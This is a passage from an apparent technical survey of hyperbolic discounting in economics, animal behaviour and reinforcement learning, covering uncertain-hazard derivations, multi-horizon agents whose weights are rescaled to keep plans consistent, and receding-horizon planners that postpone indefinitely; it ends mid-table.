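Read and colleagues suspect that social pressure pushed the patients and the business students in opposite directions, because both groups could discuss their choices. The patients' first choices were also not binding. In the food experiment, hunger and the sight of a snack may have mattered more than the passage of time. A similar problem affects a 1984 study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and changed their minds during labour. Nearly all were first-time mothers, who were learning how painful labour is. Hyperbolas describe many one-day choices well, but there is only weak evidence that hyperbolic discounting makes people reverse plans about money.

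### Sozou's derivation from an unknown risk

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, derived the hyperbola by weighting a reward by the probability that the agent will still be able to collect it. Let λ be the hazard, the risk per unit of time that the reward disappears or the agent dies before collecting it. If the agent knows λ and λ is constant, the reward can still be collected after time t with probability e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

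Now suppose the hazard is constant but the agent does not know its value. It should average the survival chances over all possible hazards, weighting each by how likely it is. Sozou considered an exponential prior with mean k, which gives each hazard λ the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average is

d(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. The hyperbola is thus a weighted mixture of exponentials, which is also the basis of a method for training hyperbolic agents.

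Rewards under high hazards tend to disappear early. A reward that has lasted a month is probably under a low hazard, so one more day adds little risk. With k = 0.2, the agent initially expects a hazard of 0.2 per day. If it knew the hazard was exactly 0.2, it would give a reward 30 days away a weight of about 0.0025. Because it is unsure, the weight is 0.143, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the hazard is much lower.

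Other priors give other discount curves. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gamma prior, which gives d(t) = 1/(1+t/b)^a for positive constants a and b. The ordinary hyperbola is the case a = 1, with k = 1/b. They prove that the total value of an endless task is guaranteed to be finite only if a is greater than 1. Under the ordinary hyperbola, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite return, however large k is.

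There is some evidence that people treat delay as a risk. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with its delay. Those whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. Halevy cites an experiment in which children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more reason to trust the person promising them.

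### Why the derivation does not justify breaking a plan

An agent that reaches day 30 with both payments still on offer has learned something about the hazard. After a time s without a loss, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of each hazard by e^(−λs). The result is another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1+ks) instead of k. The agent should therefore discount a further delay of u by

1/(1 + k_s u), where k_s = k/(1+ks).

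If k starts at 0.2, its updated value on day 30 is 0.2/7, or about 0.029. The 110 dollars due the next day is then worth 106.94 dollars, so the agent waits as it planned.

| Agent on day 30 | Value of k it uses | Worth of the 100 dollars | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on survival | 0.029 | 100 | 106.94 | 110 |
| Restarts the original curve | 0.2 | 100 | 91.67 | 100 |

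The updated weight, d(s+u)/d(s), is the original anchored curve divided by a constant, so it meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Schultheis and colleagues build the same ratio into a learning agent's value function.

Halevy shows that this holds for any pattern of risk, as long as the agent updates correctly and any impatience unrelated to risk is exponential. In his extreme example, some promises are always kept and the rest never are. If 10% of promises are worthless and γ is 0.98, the agent's day-0 weights are exactly quasi-hyperbolic with β = 0.9. It prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. When the 100 dollars is available on day 30 as promised, the agent concludes that the promise is good. It then drops the 10% penalty, values the 110 dollars at 107.80, and waits.

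Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further, arguing that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the usual reversal. They consider someone who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April rather than an eight-hour one on 15 April. If nothing has removed the task by late March, the estimated hazard has fallen, so in their view the person should be even more determined not to postpone. But the person already allowed for this lower estimate in February, because the choice of date matters only if the task is still there on 1 April. In the dollar example, the advantage of waiting grows from 1 dollar to 7 as the agent survives, while the ratio between the two values stays the same. The agent does not become less patient on either account.

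A reversal does occur if the agent ignores the evidence its own survival gives about the hazard and restarts the curve at k = 0.2. It can also occur if the hazard changes. If a new hazard, drawn from the original distribution, takes effect on day 30, the agent should use k = 0.2 again and take the 100 dollars. Had it known about the change on day 0, it would have planned to take the 100 dollars all along, so a redrawn hazard causes a reversal only when the earlier weights did not account for it. An agent that expects a new hazard every day should multiply weights by 1/1.2 for each day of delay, which is exponential discounting.

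In the model of Fedus and colleagues, each episode has a single hazard, drawn at the start and fixed until the end. The hyperbola gives the right weights at the first step. An agent that applies the same curve again at step 30 ignores what surviving thirty steps reveals about the hazard.

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves more generally that an agent's preferences between dated rewards never change as time passes if the agent maximizes expected utility and the chance of receiving a reward falls steadily from 1 towards 0 with delay. Saito concludes that biologists and psychologists cannot explain plan reversals by varying the hazard alone.

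They can do so by dropping expected utility. Many people give extra weight to certainty: they might take a sure 100 dollars over a 97% chance of 110, but prefer a 13.9% chance of 110 to a 14.3% chance of 100. In the dollar example, the first pair are the survival chances as judged on day 30, and the second pair are the chances as judged on day 0. Someone with these preferences would update correctly and still abandon the plan, because the 100 dollars has become certain. Saito proves that, in continuous time, this taste for certainty and quasi-hyperbolic reversals always occur together. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) also trace falling discount rates to the way people distort probabilities, and find a strong correlation between the two in their experiments.

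### Uncertain timing

Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, though either crop may ripen early. The bird also faces a constant risk, r, that crows will eat the fruit first.

If a reward V is due at time T and has a probability q per unit of time of arriving early, its value at the start is

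V × [ ∫ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The first term covers early arrival and the second covers arrival on the expected date. As time passes without early ripening, the bird revises both terms.

For example, suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 125 and due on day 20. Let q be 0.04 per day and r be 0.05 per day.

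| Day, if neither crop has ripened | Value of the raspberries | Value of the blackberries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9 | 72.4 | Blackberries |
| 5 | 80.5 | 80.7 | Almost equal |
| 9 | 95.3 | 88.6 | Raspberries |

Each day brings both expected dates closer, which raises both values, but it also uses up a chance of early ripening, and this loss is greater for the more valuable blackberries. When the two values are equal, the value of the blackberries is therefore rising more slowly, and the raspberries overtake them. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that such a crossing can happen only once, and always towards the smaller, earlier reward. The result depends on the chances of early arrival. If only the smaller reward could have arrived early during some period, the loss from waiting would apply to that reward instead.

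The bird has a good reason to switch because it has learned that the blackberries did not ripen early. It would gain nothing by binding itself to its first choice. Dasgupta and Maskin get a genuine inconsistency by adding that animals cannot observe the chance of early arrival in each case and have evolved urges suited to the average chance. In a laboratory where food always arrives on schedule, the same urge makes a pigeon give up the larger reward for no benefit.

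Dasgupta and Maskin's account fits experiments that Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie ran in the 1970s. Many pigeons that first chose the larger, later food switched to the smaller, earlier food when given the chance, while few switched the other way. Some pigeons, mostly those that had switched often, eventually learned to peck a key that removed the chance to switch. This behavior is consistent with an urge for the earlier food that the birds learn to work around. The experiments do not show that the urge came from uncertain timing, and Dasgupta and Maskin call for studies of the choices that different species face in the wild.

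### Noisy forecasts of the future

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that an agent can appear to discount hyperbolically while caring equally about all dates. The agent does not know how much it will enjoy a future reward, so it imagines the reward and gets a signal that is right on average but noisier for longer delays. It then combines this signal with its prior belief about rewards of that kind.

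If the prior has mean μ and variance σ_u², and the noise has variance σ_ε² t at delay t, the agent's best estimate is

μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1+αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

The estimate stays closer to μ when the signal is less reliable. When μ is zero, the average estimate is the true value multiplied by D(t), as if the agent discounted hyperbolically with k = α. The hyperbolic form depends on the noise variance growing in proportion to delay. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

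With α = 0.2, the average estimates match the values in the crossover table. On day 0, most agents choose the 110 dollars. On day 30, they see the immediate 100 dollars clearly but estimate the next day's 110 at about 92 on average, so most take the 100. An observer who knows the true values could predict this change, but the agents cannot. They also do not want to restrict their later choices, because they expect to have better information later.

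The result depends on the prior mean. An agent that expects payments of about 100 dollars would start from μ = 100 and estimate the next day's 110 at about 108, so it would wait on every date. Gabaix and Laibson argue that a mean near zero is often reasonable, because good and bad events are both common and choosing even a pleasant option means missing alternatives. They also show that when the true value lies between zero and the prior mean, delay makes a reward look better.

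Their model predicts that patience should vary with how well the agent understands the situation. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second when making an abstract choice on a screen, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with similar delays. People also tend to be more patient when they have longer to think and less patient when distracted. A fixed discount function does not predict these differences, so a curve fitted to one task may poorly predict the same agent's behaviour in another.

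## Learning hyperbolic values from several discount factors

Temporal-difference learning requires a multiplier that stays the same however far away the rewards are, and hyperbolic discounting has no such multiplier. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that multiplying the next state's value by 1/(1+kD), where D is the number of steps the transition lasts, produces hyperbolic discounting only if the whole delay fits into a single transition.

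They modelled the same ten-step wait as one state that lasts ten steps and as a chain of ten states that last one step each. With k = 1, the reward at the end has a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, in the single-state model. In the chain, every transition halves the value, so the weight is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. The learner in the chain therefore discounts exponentially with γ = 1/2, even though each update uses a hyperbolic formula. How much the learner discounts a delayed reward depends on how the programmer divided time into states.

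### A hyperbola as a mixture of exponentials

The way out is to learn many exponential values and combine them. It rests on the identity

∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ = 1/(1+kt), where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1),

and the integral runs over all discount factors from 0 to 1. For k = 1, the weight w is 1 everywhere, and the plain average of γ^t is 1/(1+t). For k = 0.2, the weight is 5γ⁴, and the integral of 5γ^(t+4) is 5/(t+5), which equals 1/(1+0.2t). This is Sozou's average over unknown hazards, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ).

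The same weights apply to whole returns, because the sum over rewards and the integral can change places as long as the sums are finite. This gives

Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ,

where Q_γ is the ordinary value of action a under the discount factor γ. Each Q_γ has a constant multiplier, so temporal-difference learning can estimate it. Fedus and colleagues prove the result for any discount function that can be written as a weighted integral of γ^t. If the hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, for example, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt), and another set of weights produces it from the same exponential values.

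Kurth-Nelson and Redish built their agent from many small learners, each with a discount factor drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the learners' estimates to choose an action. To measure its discounting, they used a procedure from animal experiments, in which they offered two rewards and varied the delay of one until the agent chose both equally often. With 200 learners, a hyperbola fit the agent's discounting almost perfectly. They also ran four designs on both versions of the wait.

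| Design | One long state | Chain of short states |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic learner | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| One exponential learner | Exponential | Exponential |
| Many exponential learners sharing one table of values | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
| Many exponential learners with separate tables | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

If the learners share a value table, each transition multiplies the shared value by the average discount factor, 1/2, so discounting over a chain of transitions is exponential instead of hyperbolic. The learners therefore have to keep separate estimates, which the agent combines only when it acts. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that it is still unknown whether people and animals discount a chain of short delays faster than one long delay, as the single hyperbolic learner would.

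### Which curves a mixture can produce

In a mixture with positive weights, the one-step factor d(t+1)/d(t) is the average of the discount factors, each weighted by its contribution at delay t. The contributions of lower discount factors shrink faster, so as the delay grows, this average stays the same or rises, and discounting never becomes steeper.

Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 that a curve is a positive mixture of exponentials exactly when it is continuous and, at positive delays, has derivatives of every order that alternate in sign, with the first never positive, the second never negative, and so on. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2019) restate this theorem for discount functions in continuous time in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*. Mathematicians call such curves completely monotone. They include exponentials, hyperbolas and the average of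 two people's exponential curves.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting drops abruptly just after the present, so it fails the continuity condition. An agent that acts in whole steps can still produce it by giving weight β to an ordinary discount factor and weight 1−β to a discount factor of 0. The discount factor of 0 counts only the immediate reward, which gives that reward its extra weight.

A mixture of discount factors cannot produce a hard cutoff, which gives full weight to the next H steps and none to anything later. The cutoff's one-step factor stays at 1 and then drops to 0, but a mixture's one-step factor cannot fall. Any positive weight on a discount factor above 0 also leaves some weight on every future date.

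Negative weights on the learned values can match a cutoff at a few delays, but this has two drawbacks. Suppose a designer wants rewards at delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps to have weights of 1, 1 and 0, using values learned with the discount factors 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The only solution is to multiply the three values by about −12.1, 23.8 and −10.6. Multipliers this large magnify any error in the learned values. The combination also gives a reward three steps ahead a weight of about −1.1, so the agent would try to avoid it.

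### The algorithm

Fedus and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values.

1. The designer picks a limited set of discount factors, ten in the Atari experiments, and packs them more closely near the top of the range. The highest one stays safely below 1 to keep learning stable.
2. A shared network turns the current state into a list of features. For each discount factor, a small output layer called a head turns these features into one value per action.
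3. After each move, every head learns by ordinary Q-learning with its own discount factor γ_i.
4. For each action, the agent replaces the integral with a sum of rectangles, adding up (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) × w(γ_i) × Q_i(s, a) over all the heads.
5. The agent takes the action with the largest sum, apart from occasional random moves to explore.

Extra heads add little computation, since most of it happens in the shared network. Unlike Kurth-Nelson and Redish's design, this one uses deliberately chosen discount factors and weights them, so the same heads can approximate other discount curves.

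The identity holds when all the heads evaluate the same fixed policy, but standard Q-learning evaluates each head as if the agent would later take the action with the highest value under that head. When the heads rank later actions differently, their values describe different plans, and the weighted sum can exceed the value of any single plan. In the choice between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 dollars on day 31, heads with γ below 0.909 assign a higher value to the 100 dollars, and the others assign a higher value to the 110. With k = 0.2, the combined value on day 0 is 15.29, while the better plan, waiting for the 110 dollars, is worth 15.28. The error is tiny here, but it can grow in tasks with many later decisions. One remedy is to train all the heads on the next action that the whole agent would choose.

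### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a task where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but take disproportionately longer. The agent trains without danger and weights rewards hyperbolically with k = 0.05. In testing, rewards are not discounted, but the agent faces a hidden risk of death at each step, drawn separately for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The expected reward of path i is then i/(1+0.05i²), which is also its hyperbolic value.

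| Path | Steps | Expected reward | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

The weighted sum of heads matched the true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single discount factor. No single exponential fits well because the chance of a low hazard keeps long paths valuable, while the chance of a high hazard lowers the value of medium-length ones.

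The agents' results differ less than their errors do. An agent with γ = 0.975 picks path 4, and no path is better. Even an agent with γ = 0.99, which overestimates the value of path 7 by a factor of two and chooses it, loses only about 9% of the available reward by the formula. Accurate values would matter more if the best path were closed, or if the agent had to weigh these rewards against others.

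The advantage also depends on knowing the hazard. With k set to 0.1, twice the true value, the agent's error rose to 0.493. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Lowering the highest discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 also raised the error, from 0.002 to 0.233, because only the heads with the highest discount factors can supply the hyperbola's long tail.

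Plan reversals cannot occur in Pathworld because the agent makes its only decision at the first step. It has no later decision at which restarting the discount curve could change its plan.

### Atari games and the auxiliary task

For a harder test, Fedus and colleagues added the heads to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games that combines several earlier improvements to Q-learning. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

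Unlike Rainbow, the hyperbolic agent learned values for many horizons and acted on their weighted sum. To separate these two effects, the researchers built another agent that learned the same values but acted only on those for a single discount factor. It did nearly as well, and they found no significant difference between the two. They therefore credit the improvement over Rainbow to the extra learning. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an additional training objective that can improve the shared network's features.

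The agent that learned the auxiliary task but acted on a single discount factor beat Rainbow on 39 of 60 games, lost on 18 and tied on 3. The auxiliary task raised its score on Seaquest from about 11,800 to 65,000 but lowered its score on Private Eye from about 21,600 to 900. The extra heads also worked poorly with Rainbow's method of replaying its most surprising experiences more often, perhaps because the method averaged the surprise over all the heads.

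There were two good reasons to expect little benefit from acting on hyperbolic values in these games. First, as Fedus and colleagues point out, Atari games have nothing like a hidden hazard that changes from episode to episode. Second, the settings they list for their Atari agents cap the discount factor at 0.99. With that cap, a positive mixture of heads can give a reward 1,000 steps ahead at most 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one, while a true hyperbola with the listed k of 0.01 would give it 0.09 times the weight. The agents therefore lacked the slow decline at long delays that distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential.

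### Fixed weights restart the curve

The weights in the sum are the same at every step of an episode, so the agent restarts the hyperbolic discount at each step, measuring delays from that step. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting value function and policy are static, although the best policy for a hyperbolic objective should change with time. Moghimi and colleagues call the method theoretically incoherent because the agent optimizes an objective that resets at every step, so its behaviour may not be optimal for any single objective.

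With k = 0.2, an agent with fixed weights reproduces the reversal in the dollar example. It plans on day 0 to wait for the 110 dollars, but takes the 100 on day 30. Each head discounts exponentially and never changes its preference between the two payments, but the heads' relative influence on the agent's choice changes. On day 0, the heads with low discount factors give both payments almost no value, so the heads with high discount factors determine the choice. On day 30, the payments are close enough for the heads with low discount factors to affect the choice too.

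The repair is to multiply the weight of head i by γ_i^t, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1:

w_{i,t} = w_i γ_i^t / (w_1 γ_1^t + w_2 γ_2^t + … + w_m γ_m^t).

At step t, the combined weight on a reward u steps ahead is the sum of w_{i,t} × γ_i^u, which equals d(t+u)/d(t). This is the anchored curve divided by a constant, so it meets the condition for time consistency. The factor γ_i^t shrinks fastest for impatient heads, so patient heads gain influence as the episode goes on. This reweighting is the same updating on survival that keeps a hyperbolic agent's plans consistent when the hazard is unknown.

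| Weights on day 30 | Average discount factor | Share of weight on heads that prefer to wait | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.833 | 38% | 91.67 | 100 |
| Multiplied by γ^30 and rescaled | 0.972 | 96% | 106.94 | 110 |

Each head learns with its own constant discount factor, so temporal-difference learning works as before. The changes are that the network receives the time step as an input and all heads learn from the next action with the highest combined, time-adjusted value. The mixture also suits endless tasks better than an exact hyperbola, because its one-step factor approaches the highest discount factor in the set rather than 1.

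Schultheis and colleagues pursue the same kind of objective by learning one value function of state and time, without separate heads for different discount factors. They train a network to satisfy a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. This method handles discount curves that no positive mixture of exponentials can produce, but the designer must supply a model of how the environment behaves.

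### How much the repair helps

Moghimi and colleagues compared the repaired agent with its fixed-weight counterpart on 50 Atari games, using ten heads, k = 0.05 and three training runs per game. They trained each agent on 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, and left out some especially hard games. The repaired agent scored higher on 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.89% and a median gain of 18.14%.

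Part of this gain might come from the repaired agent's access to the time step, so the researchers gave the time step to another fixed-weight agent. They also compared the repaired agent with two exponential agents.

| Comparison agent | Sees the time step | Games on which the repaired agent scored higher | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
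| Ten heads, acting only on the highest discount factor | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One discount factor of 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The mean gain over the time-aware agent was 15.73%. Moghimi and colleagues attribute this remaining advantage to time consistency. This comparison is the fairest of the four, but it does not rule out another explanation.

The two agents also differ in patience. With the paper's settings, the most patient head keeps about 1% of the weight throughout an episode in the fixed-weight agent. In the other agent, its weight rises from about 1% at the start to about 46% at step 1,000. The score is the undiscounted total reward in an episode, so it favours far-sighted play whether or not the agent keeps to its plans.

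This difference is larger because the sum of rectangles used in the approximation starts from a discount factor of 0, and the head at that end receives about a third of the total weight. A reward one step away therefore has about 0.65 times the weight of an immediate one, instead of the 0.95 given by the intended hyperbola. The repaired agent drops this head after the first step, because 0^t is zero from then on. The fixed-weight agent keeps it at every step, so it behaves more like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a strong bias towards the present.

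The experiments do not include an agent that always acts on its most patient head and also receives the time step as input, though such an agent would help to separate the effects of consistency and patience. They also do not count how often an agent abandoned a plan. The results are good evidence that agents play Atari better with the repaired weights than with the fixed ones, but weaker evidence that abandoned plans caused the difference.

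### Four uses of the word "reversal"

Moghimi and colleagues say that a static policy cannot capture preference reversals, but the fixed-weight agent in the dollar example does reverse its plan. The conflict is mostly about terminology, because these papers use "reversal" for several different events.

| Work | What "reversal" refers to | Does the agent abandon its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurth-Nelson and Redish | A switch to the smaller reward as both rewards draw near | Yes |
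| Fedus and colleagues | Different choices between a near pair and a distant pair, judged on the same day | Not shown |
| Schultheis and colleagues | A change of action during an episode under one anchored objective | No |
| Moghimi and colleagues | The near and distant pairs again, and a hyperbolic agent's greater preference for an early goal | No |

In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent receives a steady income that it can either spend for immediate reward or invest to earn interest later. It spends at first, when the risk of the episode ending may be high, and starts investing once its continued survival suggests that the risk is low. In another simulation, the agent first goes for a small reward nearby and later for a larger one far away. Both changes are part of the original plan, and both go from impatience to patience, the opposite of the usual preference reversal.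 An exponential agent's policy in the same tasks does not change with time.

Moghimi and colleagues simulate an investor who can buy an early goal halfway through a period or save for a later goal that is worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of runs, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. The hyperbolic agent reached the later goal in 59% of runs, compared with 70% for the exponential agent. The two agents have different preferences, and each follows a policy chosen for its own anchored objective without changing plans along the way.

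An agent with a static policy therefore cannot follow a plan to change its behaviour based only on elapsed time. It can still break a plan, because its state changes as a reward approaches.

### Weights that adapt to the state

Later work keeps the separate heads but lets the agent learn how to combine them. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, July 2026) begins by measuring how the best single discount factor varies between tasks in a small grid world. Effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best when an agent had to collect 40 scattered items, and horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked best when it had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava. A horizon of 128 steps was best in a four-room task where a large prize disappears after a time limit but a few small rewards remain.

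Their agent learns ten tables of values, with discount factors from 0.5 to 1. A small network called a gate takes the current state as input and outputs a weight for each table. The researchers train the gate to make the combined values satisfy the Bellman equation with γ = 1. The training target is therefore the undiscounted total reward of the episode, and the shorter horizons only help to estimate it.

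The agent faced the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, in ten runs. Its return stayed between 36 and 40 points, similar to the returns of agents with the best single discount factors. In the four-room task, it collected the disappearing prize in every run, including some in which an agent with only the same discount factor failed to. But it was less reliable at collecting the small rewards afterwards.

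The gate chose a good discount factor for the first task and in all but two runs of the second. In the four-room task, it settled on a good one in only four runs and favoured poorer ones in five others. High returns therefore do not prove that the gate found the right horizon. The researchers also helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration at each change of task and switching to a learning rate they had tuned for the new task. Samiei and colleagues call for more runs and for comparisons with other adaptive methods.

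Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, use a rule instead of a learned gate. The agent gives more weight to short horizons when the heads' combined estimates are about equal for all actions, and more weight to long horizons when one action clearly stands out. In three simple control tasks with ten runs each, this agent scored 5% to 17% better than one they describe as hyperbolic, although the largest of these differences was not statistically significant. The comparison is weak evidence about Fedus and colleagues' method, because the "hyperbolic" agent averaged its heads equally instead of using the weights from the integral.

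Albelaihi and Altahhan designed their rule to improve learning, and it does not make the agent's plans consistent. The weights depend on how clear the choice looks in the current state, not on how much time has passed. If that clarity stays the same, the agent restarts the same mixture at every step, as the fixed-weight agent does. If the clarity changes, the agent's preference between two future rewards can change too.

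## Planners whose horizon moves forward at every step

Receding-horizon planners discount the future by ignoring everything beyond a fixed window, even though they have no explicit discount curve. They restart this window from the current step each time they plan.

### The planning loop

A receding-horizon planner has a model that predicts how each action will change its environment. It repeats four operations:

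1. It observes the current state.
2. It uses the model to find the sequence of H actions with the highest total reward.
3. It carries out the first action and discards the rest of the sequence.
4. It returns to the first operation with a window of the same length.

Engineers call this model predictive control, or MPC. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) write in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* that the method came from the process-control industry, and that its early users had no mathematical guarantee it would work. Planners use a window because finding the best plan for an endless future usually takes too much computation. They replan because events differ from the model's predictions. A building's heating controller, for example, has to respond when the weather or the price of electricity changes. Such a change of plan is not a plan reversal,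 but a planner can also change its plan when everything has gone as predicted.

The window is equivalent to the discount function

d(t) = 1 for t = 0, 1, …, H−1, and d(t) = 0 for t ≥ H,

where the planner measures t from the present. At each step, the weight of one new date jumps from 0 to 1, so the weights fail Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

### Endless postponement

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly such a planner can do. In their example, the agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, or continue and collect nothing at that step. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The table compares a planner that looks two steps ahead with an exponential agent that has a discount factor of 0.9.

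| Chance | Reward for stopping | Two-step planner's plan on arrival | Exponential agent's value at the start for stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Stop at chance 2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Stop at chance 3 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 3/4 | Stop at chance 4 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 4/5 | Stop at chance 5 | 0.583 |

At the first chance, the two-step planner compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second chance, its horizon includes 3/4, so it waits again. It always plans to stop at the next step but never does, so it earns nothing.

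A longer window does not help, because a planner with a hundred-step window always aims for the last chance in that window, which stays 99 steps away. A one-step planner takes the 1/2 and does better than the two-step and hundred-step planners. The two-step planner would earn 2/3 if it carried out its whole first plan before replanning.

The exponential agent stops at the third chance, as it planned from the start. At that point, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general, an exponential agent stops at the first chance n for which n + 1 is at least the square root of its effective horizon. An agent with γ = 0.999 therefore waits until the 31st chance and collects about 0.97.

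The task is unusual because waiting carries no penalty and the reward always improves. An agent with no discounting and an unlimited horizon would have no best time to stop, since every chance is worse than the next. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, yet serious inconsistency seems rare, and they suggest this is because most strategic games do not have rewards of this kind.

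### Reversals towards the later reward

A receding-horizon planner and a hyperbolic discounter can both abandon their plans, but in opposite directions. Suppose a planner with a 31-day window can have 100 dollars on day 30 or 110 dollars on day 31.

| Date of judgment | Days in the window | Worth of the 100 dollars | Worth of the 110 dollars | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 to 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
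| Day 1 | 1 to 31 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Day 30 | 30 to 60 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

On day 0, the window ends just before the 110-dollar payment, so the planner intends to take the 100 dollars. On day 1, the window includes the 110 dollars, and the planner switches to it. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 instead plans at first to wait for the 110 dollars, then switches to the 100 dollars as that payment gets closer.

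The direction of a preference change depends on how the one-step discount factor, d(t+1)/d(t), varies with delay. As the delays to two rewards shrink, the agent compares them using factors from earlier in its discount curve. Under hyperbolic discounting, these earlier factors are lower, so the later reward loses value relative to the earlier one. The later reward gains relative value under an equal-weight window, where the factor is 1 at short delays and falls to 0 at the edge. A planner with such a window can never switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one. Once the later reward is inside the window, the earlier one is too, and both keep their full weight until the planner has to choose.

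The same holds for a pleasure with a delayed penalty. If an indulgence gives a reward of 100 on day 30 and a penalty of 110 on day 31, the window planner plans to indulge until the penalty enters its window, then plans to abstain. The hyperbolic agent plans to abstain and then indulges. Receding-horizon planners therefore break their plans, as people do, but they do not reproduce the shift towards immediate reward that hyperbolic discounting was meant to explain. Their repeated delays come from pursuing a larger reward rather than from avoiding an immediate penalty, so they differ from human procrastination, though they may look similar.

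These reversals are not always harmful. With the 31-day window, replanning raises the planner's earnings from 100 to 110 dollars, so binding it to its first plan would lose it 10 dollars. In the stopping task, however, binding the two-step planner to its first plan would raise its earnings from 0 to 2/3.

### Horizon-reset procrastination in a trained controller

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a neural network that controls simulated robots. The network receives camera images and a picture of the goal, and outputs a plan of five blocks with five actions each. A separate, frozen network called a world model predicts where the plan will lead. The failure appeared in PushT, a task in which the controlling network has to push a T-shaped object into a target position within 50 actions.

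The original training objective scored a plan mainly by its predicted distance from the goal at the end of the fifth block. The controller succeeded in 52% of episodes when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it ran all five blocks before replanning. Bansal and colleagues had expected frequent replanning to help, because it lets a controller correct its mistakes. They called the problem "horizon-reset procrastination". Each plan reached the goal in its last block, but the controller carried out only the first block before making a new plan with a new last block.

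This objective effectively puts nearly all the weight on a delay of five blocks and restarts the count after each block. Running the whole plan keeps the deadline fixed for five blocks, which explains why the same controller did much better that way.

Unlike the planner in the stopping task, this controller gained nothing from delay. Bansal and colleagues compared two plans for reaching a goal one block away. One arrived in the first block and stayed there, while the other approached gradually and arrived in the fifth. Both ended at a predicted distance of 0.0140, so training on the final distance did not favor the faster plan.

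They changed the point at which the objective measures arrival. Each training goal is an image from later in the same recording, so the number of blocks until it occurred (its offset) is known. The new objective takes the predicted distance to the goal at that offset and adds half the average distance over the remaining blocks, to encourage the controller to stay at the goal. It gives the late plan a loss of 0.1056 and the prompt plan 0.0221. The controller never receives the offset, so it has to determine when it can arrive.

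| Planner | Success when replanning after each block | Success when running all five blocks |
|---|---|---|
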